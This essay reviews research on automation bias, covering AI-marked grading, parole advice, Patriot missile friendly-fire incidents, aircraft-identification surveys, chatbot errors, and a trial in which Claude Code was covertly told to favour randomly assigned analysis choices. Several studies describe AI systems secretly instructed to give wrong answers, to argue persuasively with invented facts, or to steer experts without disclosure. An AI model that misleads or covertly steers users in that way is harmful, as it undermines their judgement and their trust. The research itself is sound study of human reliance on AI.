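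Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent and responsible for its decision. The evidence for this is thin. Teachers answered the questions about competence after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had done. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague on average, which is hard to reconcile with deferring to it for its competence. Alternatively, people may expect a machine to be strict and a colleague to be kind, and so see less need to correct a low mark from a machine.

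Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reported that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. In the paper itself, the effect was statistically significant in those groups and not in their counterparts, but the estimates for some of the groups overlap, so those groups may not differ.

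The AI label mattered to the Greek teachers and to the people judging faces but not to the Dutch participants, possibly because the human alternatives differed. The Dutch research compared an algorithm with a human expert, whereas the others compared an AI with an ordinary colleague or an anonymous stranger. People may follow an AI about as readily as an expert and more readily than a peer, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

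### Showing people the AI's bias

People might correct for a system's bias against a group if they knew about it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no legal expertise. The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from real records. The researchers had reassigned race and sex so that the same histories appeared equally often in each group. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were simulated and right exactly half the time.

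Daish and colleagues measured bias as the gap between a participant's accuracy for black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. This gap averaged 26.6 points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the chart. The researchers conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

However, chance can produce a gap of this kind even if nobody is biased, and that gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. With four black and four white candidates, a participant who gets three right in one group and two in the other has a gap of 25 points. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. Unbiased people with that accuracy would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance, at least as large as the gaps in the study. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand showed the number of decisions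 did not matter, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the charts reduced bias, or that the participants were biased in the first place.

The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias either, which the researchers measured by how often people agreed with the AI. Participants agreed with 58.9% of recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it. Agreement is usually a poor measure, but it is more useful here because the advice was no better than a coin toss, so someone who ignored it would have agreed about half the time. Participants would reach 59% agreement if they followed the advice in about 18% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

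## Soldiers identifying aircraft with a decision aid

A missile crew may have only a minute to decide whether an object on its radar is an enemy. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Official reviews of both incidents mention how much the crews trusted the system.

Patriot's software tracks objects on radar and classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the crew authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. Only semi-automatic mode leaves the decision to a person, as a decision-support system does.

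### The British Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

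Friendly aircraft carry equipment that automatically answers a coded radio signal, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missing answer must have seemed to confirm the software's classification, but the software had also used it to classify the object, so it was not independent evidence.

The inquiry listed contributing factors, some of them technical, without ranking them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The software's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.

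Other factors were procedural. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

Training was the factor most closely related to automation bias. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

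A working IFF would have prevented the shooting however much the crew trusted the software, and narrower criteria might have too. The crew also had almost no independent evidence to check the symbol against. If this was automation bias, the Army had trained them into it. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

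### The American jets

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

Accounts of the second shootdown differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others involved more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same error for the same reason, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

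Hawley attributes the false missile track to electromagnetic interference and doubts that anyone meant to fire. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before the system fired. When the track appeared, an officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18.

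According to Central Command, people accepted a wrong classification and acted on it, which is a commission error. Hawley also says they accepted the classification, but he attributes the firing to an officer who did not know, or had forgotten, which mode the batteries were in. Training people to question the software's classifications would help with the first problem, but the second also requires a clearer warning that an order will cause the system to fire.

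### What the reviews said about trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false alarms as true ones. So software can be right about almost every aircraft while half of its missile warnings are wrong, and a crew trained to trust it may not realise this.

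Hawley (2007) explicitly named automation bias in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an assessment that a general had requested after the incidents. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but this did not reach crew training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard". Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions behind these problems years earlier.

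Hawley had some stake in this diagnosis, having warned about this kind of over-reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also pointed to training that taught crews to trust the system. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more weight on how the military buys software. He argues that Patriot's developers didn't test it with users until it was too late to change the basic design, and so set the crews up to fail. The two explanations are compatible, since a poor design can leave crews with little choice but to trust the system.

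None of the reviews could measure automation bias. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but this figure leaves out any false alarms on which crews held their fire. The reviews also had no comparison with crews working without the software, who could hardly have identified a distant object in a minute. The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

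Friendly fire incidents have continued. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified and shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. The Navy judged the incident preventable. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that a US F-16 pilot had to eject in December 2026 after another American aircraft targeted the jet by mistake. But misidentification alone is not evidence of automation bias, because people also misidentify aircraft without automated advice.

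### A survey in nine countries

An experiment can control the advice people receive and record their judgment before they see it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or enemy.

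After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants judged ten aircraft, with ten seconds for each of the first five and seven for each of the rest. In the later rounds, the pictures also showed less of each aircraft. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

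Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, regardless of the participant's skill. If participants rarely changed answers that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the cases where it contradicted them. They switched most often for the extensively tested human analyst, but when the source was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI than for the human.

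Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people with a little knowledge of AI would rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the lowest scores, 25% among those in the middle range and 16% among those with the highest.

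The differences are modest, and the fall at the top of the index depends on relatively few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on its 0-to-1 scale. The switch rate also counts both good and bad changes of mind, but Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at switches that either corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that AI background helped them tell good advice from bad, although it is unclear how general knowledge of AI would help them spot the pictures the algorithm had got wrong. People who knew more about AI may instead have taken more care over the task.

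The participants also did little better than chance at the task, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%, when guessing would give 50%). Much of their over-reliance may therefore have come from ignorance rather than automation bias.

### Cadets and the public

In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

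| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, adjusted share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

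The public changed their answers more often than the cadets did and followed wrong AI advice more than twice as often. Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. They don't explain why these rates differ from those in the table, but in both sets of figures the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

Neither group switched significantly more for an AI than for a human. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested (8.5% compared with 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. In this experiment, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right, although it makes sense to give more weight to a tested system.

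The cadets might have followed wrong advice less often just because they were reluctant to change any answer. Ruling this out requires knowing how often they accepted correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of the easier AI rounds in both groups. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so this would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers seem to have counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so someone who was already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed would count as averse.

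This may hide a result in the cadets' favour. If the cadets' first answers were right more often than the public's, as they were in practice, more of their supposed rejections were cases with nothing to correct. They would then have rejected fewer real corrections than the public did, which would support the researchers' conclusion that cadets used the advice better.

Kahn and colleagues' real-world example of aversion is also doubtful. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. According to Ding, Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show the rate of climb, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. The computer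 may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing. If the crew misread the display or looked up the wrong aircraft, they did not reject the system's advice.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and education about AI, but neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice in the experiment. They tested only for a straight-line relationship, which could miss a rise and fall like the one in the earlier survey. The cadets may also have relied on the advice less because they were better at recognising the aircraft. The practice score did not predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds are only a rough measure of ability.

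The groups differed in other ways too. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022. The cadets answered three years later, when they had seen far more of AI. They had also volunteered in return for a little course credit and may have tried harder. A comparison with civilian students at an American university in the same year would better show the effect of military training.

### From a survey to combat

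The time limits put participants under some pressure, but their mistakes could not kill anyone. A Patriot crew may be killed if it ignores a real anti-radiation missile, and may kill its own side if it fires at a false one. The survey cannot show whether fear would make people check more carefully or obey more quickly.

In the easier rounds, participants could also compare the advice with the picture, and they gave their own answer first. The crew that shot down the Tornado instead saw a symbol that already contained the software's conclusion. The survey advice was wrong half the time, whereas Patriot crews had learned to trust their software, which would tend to make them check it less. For these reasons, soldiers in combat could follow a far higher share of wrong recommendations than the 8.3% that cadets followed. The survey also did not test omission errors, such as missing an enemy aircraft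 that the software had labelled friendly.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel on such a simple task. The cadets' results are evidence against this, and cadets may also differ from experienced operators. The Army's tests of new Patriot software resemble combat more closely because they use the real system. After 2003, the Army began teaching crews that Patriot could be wrong and how to query its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in the software tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

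## Wrong answers from chatbots in everyday and office tasks

A cockpit warning or a radar symbol concerns one kind of event, so its users have some chance to learn how often it is wrong. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and a good summary of a contract is little guide to whether the chatbot will work out a tax deduction correctly. Warning systems also stay silent most of the time, whereas a chatbot nearly always gives an answer, usually with reasons.

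Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Readers are also usually trying to finish a task, not looking for errors. In one experiment they review, people choosing a car found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when they made less accurate decisions with it.

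Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it. Suppose an employee asks the company's chatbot how much leave remains, gets a wrong answer, and books a holiday based on it. The employee may never have doubted the answer, may have doubted it but not bothered to open the leave policy, or may have opened the policy and misread it. Nearly all the studies in the review measured whether people relied on the AI, and few measured what happened before that. We therefore usually have to infer from the design of the experiment whether people fail to notice errors or are unwilling to look for them.

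### Knowing where the tool fails

The best-known experiment on office work is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), for which Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some used the language model GPT-4, some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts, and the rest had no AI. On 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and scored 40% higher for quality than those without AI.

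Other consultants received a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, the consultants had to compare the figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

Comparison with the group that worked without AI shows that GPT-4 led about one consultant in five into an error they would otherwise have avoided. The researchers picked the case because it was difficult for the model, so the result does not show how often this happens in consulting. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). Much stronger models were available by then, and a current one might well solve the case.

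The finding about the consultants has lasted better. They could not see that this task differed from the ones GPT-4 did well. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do, which does not follow what people find easy or hard. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described the leading systems as jagged. The systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. The boundary moves when a model improves, so users have to learn again which tasks it does well.

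Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested what people conclude from seeing a tool's errors. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them.

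At the success rates shown in the demonstration, a tool that failed once in ten tries was worth 45 cents a try, and one that failed half the time was worth 25 cents. Participants bid an average of 27 and 21 cents. They undervalued the better tool and hardly distinguished it from the worse one, although they had just seen a summary of its results. Some of this may have been caution, since participants had to write their own descriptions and may have expected to do worse than the examples.

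Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is harder to predict. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people may not mind a tool that fails at easy things, at least when somebody points out every failure to them, which nobody did for the consultants.

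### Giving up "I don't know"

People who don't know the answer and can't trust the tool can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Written sources rarely mention such details, so the language model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, made up an answer almost every time. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question.

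In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could ask the AI. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Later experiments added money. Participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the results from 843 people, half of whom saw a reminder of the payment with every question:

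| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% |
| Correct, no payment | 28% | 11% |
| Correct, payment for accuracy | 27% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer a little more often and got more right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgement, not their capacity to do so. That is true of part of the effect, but most of it remained when money was at stake. At the rates in the table, paid participants with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence, so the larger loss was not trivial.

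The confidence ratings suggest that people mistakenly believed the AI, which I think is a simpler and better explanation for the rest than unwillingness. In another of the experiments, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, and it was still 74 with AI when wrong answers cost money. Under this payment rule, anyone who thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong should give it, so people who were 74% sure were right to answer, given what they believed.

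Participants got no feedback and could not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Someone used to chatbots that are mostly right might reasonably expect this one to be right too. Following its advice may therefore have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was nearly always wrong.

Still, the AI's advice replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Across the experiments, unpaid participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it, though some of the correct answers without AI must have been lucky guesses. The effect also did not depend on people choosing to ask the AI. When its answer appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, unpaid participants declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with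 35% without AI.

### Cognitive surrender

Some researchers think that people with a chatbot at hand often stop reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They present it as broader than automation bias, which they tie to particular omission and commission errors. But automation bias is usually defined more broadly than that, and the two ideas largely overlap.

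Shaw and Nave used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10. In the first study, 359 people answered seven such questions, and 238 of them could consult ChatGPT on each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others.

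Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When the chatbot was wrong, those who had opened the chat gave its answer about 80% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people make the same mistake without it. Participants without AI got only 45.8% right. With AI available, accuracy was 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong.

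Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People consulted the chat on only 53% of those questions, so if an unopened chat had no effect, the drop was about 27 points on the questions where they did consult it. By this estimate, when people gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot, they would have avoided the error alone about a third of the time.

The study recorded answers, not reasoning, so we can't tell whether participants who followed the chatbot's wrong advice had stopped thinking. Someone who read its explanation carefully and found it convincing would have given the same answer as someone who just copied the number. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, which suggests that the ability to spot the mistake mattered as well as effort.

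In the third study, half of 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave see the payments and feedback as a partial cure. But the paid group also did better without AI, scoring 64% compared with 42% for the unpaid group. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group scored 46%, 18 points lower than without AI, and the unpaid group scored 31%, 11 points lower. Money and feedback made people better at the questions, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from a wrong answer. These comparisons are rough because each person answered only one question without AI.

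### An assistant that is always wrong

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback alone. Their participants, mostly psychology undergraduates, answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and did no better than chance. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some participants, the AI argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

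In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. After the assistant gave four wrong answers in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to the final question. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an assistant that had always been right.

The result falls short of showing that people obeyed an adviser they knew to be useless. The researchers gave each participant a final question they were very unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant was right on about half of these questions, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also gave their ratings after learning the answer to the last question, and may have trusted the assistant more a few minutes earlier.

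One of the other experiments repeated the first without feedback. Another took the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer.

| Adopted the assistant's answer to the final question | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
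| Participant unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and almost half of the people it had misled four times gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. Most people in that position kept their answer when they had received feedback. People seem to have followed the assistant because they didn't notice its errors, since they resisted it once they learned that it had been wrong. Feedback this quick is rare at work. A bad business plan may take a year to fail, and may fail for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Some choices have no single right answer.

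Jones and colleagues also tested how much the argument itself contributed by showing some participants only one line naming the supposedly correct answer, with no conversation. Only 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who talked to the assistant. Sánchez had found no direct test of whether fluent explanations make wrong medical advice more persuasive; this comparison addresses the question outside medicine. In a further experiment, other participants acted as advisers and persuaded people of a false answer on 33% of the final questions, compared with 63% for the AI. However, the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake has no such instructions and might back down when a user objects.

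Conversation also gave people some chance to notice a false argument. In the first four conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the one-line messages, they were no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. People already felt confident about these questions, so they may have known enough to spot a bad argument. When they were unsure, they did not favour right answers over wrong ones.

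### Poor detection or unwillingness to check?

The students in these experiments were not supposed to look anything up, so their errors can't show that people are unwilling to check. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether their participants consulted other sources. Putting the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer reveals more about whether people are willing to check.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, which involved 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made four of the last seven wrong.

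Workers caught 82% of wrong-digit errors and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that depended on a finer point of the rules. This looks more like ignorance than deference to AI, since deferential workers would have accepted that figure. No group read the tables without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused.

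Beck and colleagues tested whether extra work made people less willing to object. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These workers marked slightly fewer figures as wrong, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. In one analysis their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the others (68% compared with 66%), and in another there was no difference. Some may have noticed an error but let it pass to avoid the typing, which would be a failure to report rather than a failure to check.

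A bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no difference, as one would expect if they were already trying but lacked the knowledge. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and most workers had no chance of winning it. Workers with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, even after the researchers controlled for time spent on the task. Rushing therefore does not fully explain the missed errors, although time on screen is a crude measure of how carefully someone reads.

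The film questions are better evidence of unwillingness, because payment alone made people consult the AI less and get more answers right. The consultants may be the best evidence. Most of their colleagues solved the same case without AI, so ignorance cannot explain the extra errors, and they had the spreadsheet and interviews to compare. But we cannot tell from the share of correct answers whether the consultants who went wrong had skipped the interviews or had read them and found GPT-4's account more convincing. To find out, researchers could record which documents people open before they accept a chatbot's answer, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did with the readings in their process-control experiment.

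## Experts making judgement calls with AI agents

Researchers could count errors in the consultants' business case, the film questions and the emissions tables because all three had right answers. Much expert work consists of choices with no single right answer. An analyst testing whether a programme works, for example, has to decide what to measure, whom to compare and which cases to include, and two competent analysts may decide differently without either being wrong.

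AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step work, now take part in experts' judgement calls. A chatbot gives an answer for the user to act on, while an agent inspects the data, writes and runs the code, and reports the result itself. The agent also describes the options along the way, so a user who wants to question a choice starts from the agent's own account of it. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, describes the usual assumption that experts who hand over the work still make the decisions that matter.

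### A trial with hidden preferences

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, statistical methods for estimating what effect something had. The participants used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service that farms could choose to join. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

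The task involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment*, by the data analyst Stephen Turner (2026), reproduces the two defensible options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not |
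| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions. Because the agent's preference was assigned at random, it gave no information about which option was better, and a group that ignored it would have matched it about half the time.

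The participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. So about 86% picked a given option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points. If the preference had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But with only 50 participants, the true effect could be anything from zero to roughly 35 points.

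The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. Suppose the advice raises a farm's yield per hectare by 6% and its costs by 4%. The service easily meets the board's requirement if the measure is yield per hectare, but fails if it is yield relative to cost, which rises by only about 2%. The choice of measure therefore largely determines the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The four coin flips used to assign the preferences have 16 possible outcomes, with about three participants for each, so the 82% needs confirming in a larger group.

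A recommendation that contradicted the participant's own estimate would be closer to a clear mistake. The agent's preference raised the rate of such recommendations by 23 points, but this increase could easily be due to chance.

### Persuaded or going along

The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German news site KIberblick. Many participants probably had no view at that point, so the agent's argument could anchor their judgement. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

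Some people took a side before the agent gave its view. When the agent then disagreed, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These figures probably rest on only a few dozen decisions, but they show that the agent also changed opinions people already held.

The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. An expert in causal inference hardly needs an agent to explain the two ways of comparing farms. But choosing between yield per hectare and yield relative to cost depends more on knowledge of farming, so deferring to the agent on that choice may be more reasonable. The 86% figure averages over both kinds of decision. According to 凤凰网, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the agent's influence, although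 a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference.

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The results do not fully support the headline in KIberblick that the experts followed the agent without noticing. People who have to justify a method normally give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them. Some of the arguments must also have been standard ones that an expert would have given anyway, though this does not explain the near-identical wording. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or just went along. The difference hardly matters to someone reading the finished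 report, because neither the justification nor the analyst's sense of ownership shows how much the agent decided. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### Fewer serious flaws

The agent also improved the work in ways that are easier to check. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

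These figures are less certain than the 86%. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, and coin flips were used only to set what it favoured. The people without it were a small separate group who may have been less skilled or less motivated. The gap of 49 points is large, though, so such differences probably don't explain all of it.

An employer who only counted mistakes would see the agent as a clear improvement. They would miss that coin flips had settled most of the choices, because none of those choices was a mistake. As KIberblick points out, a review that only looks for errors cannot find this kind of influence.

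Agents do not always reduce errors either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with one agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect weaker skills among those who delegated most. Still, the finding suggests that the low rate of flaws in the farming task may not carry over to other tasks or agents.

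### How much the trial proves

Hidden instructions made the agent take sides, and an ordinary agent might present both options more evenly. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, which is partly to be expected given its instructions. The 86% therefore shows how far an agent can move people when it argues for one side, and agents in everyday use may influence them less.

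The agent was not neutral even when the researchers assigned it no preferences, and it chose the same five options in 91% of those runs. Nobody has measured how strongly it would argue for those options to a participant.

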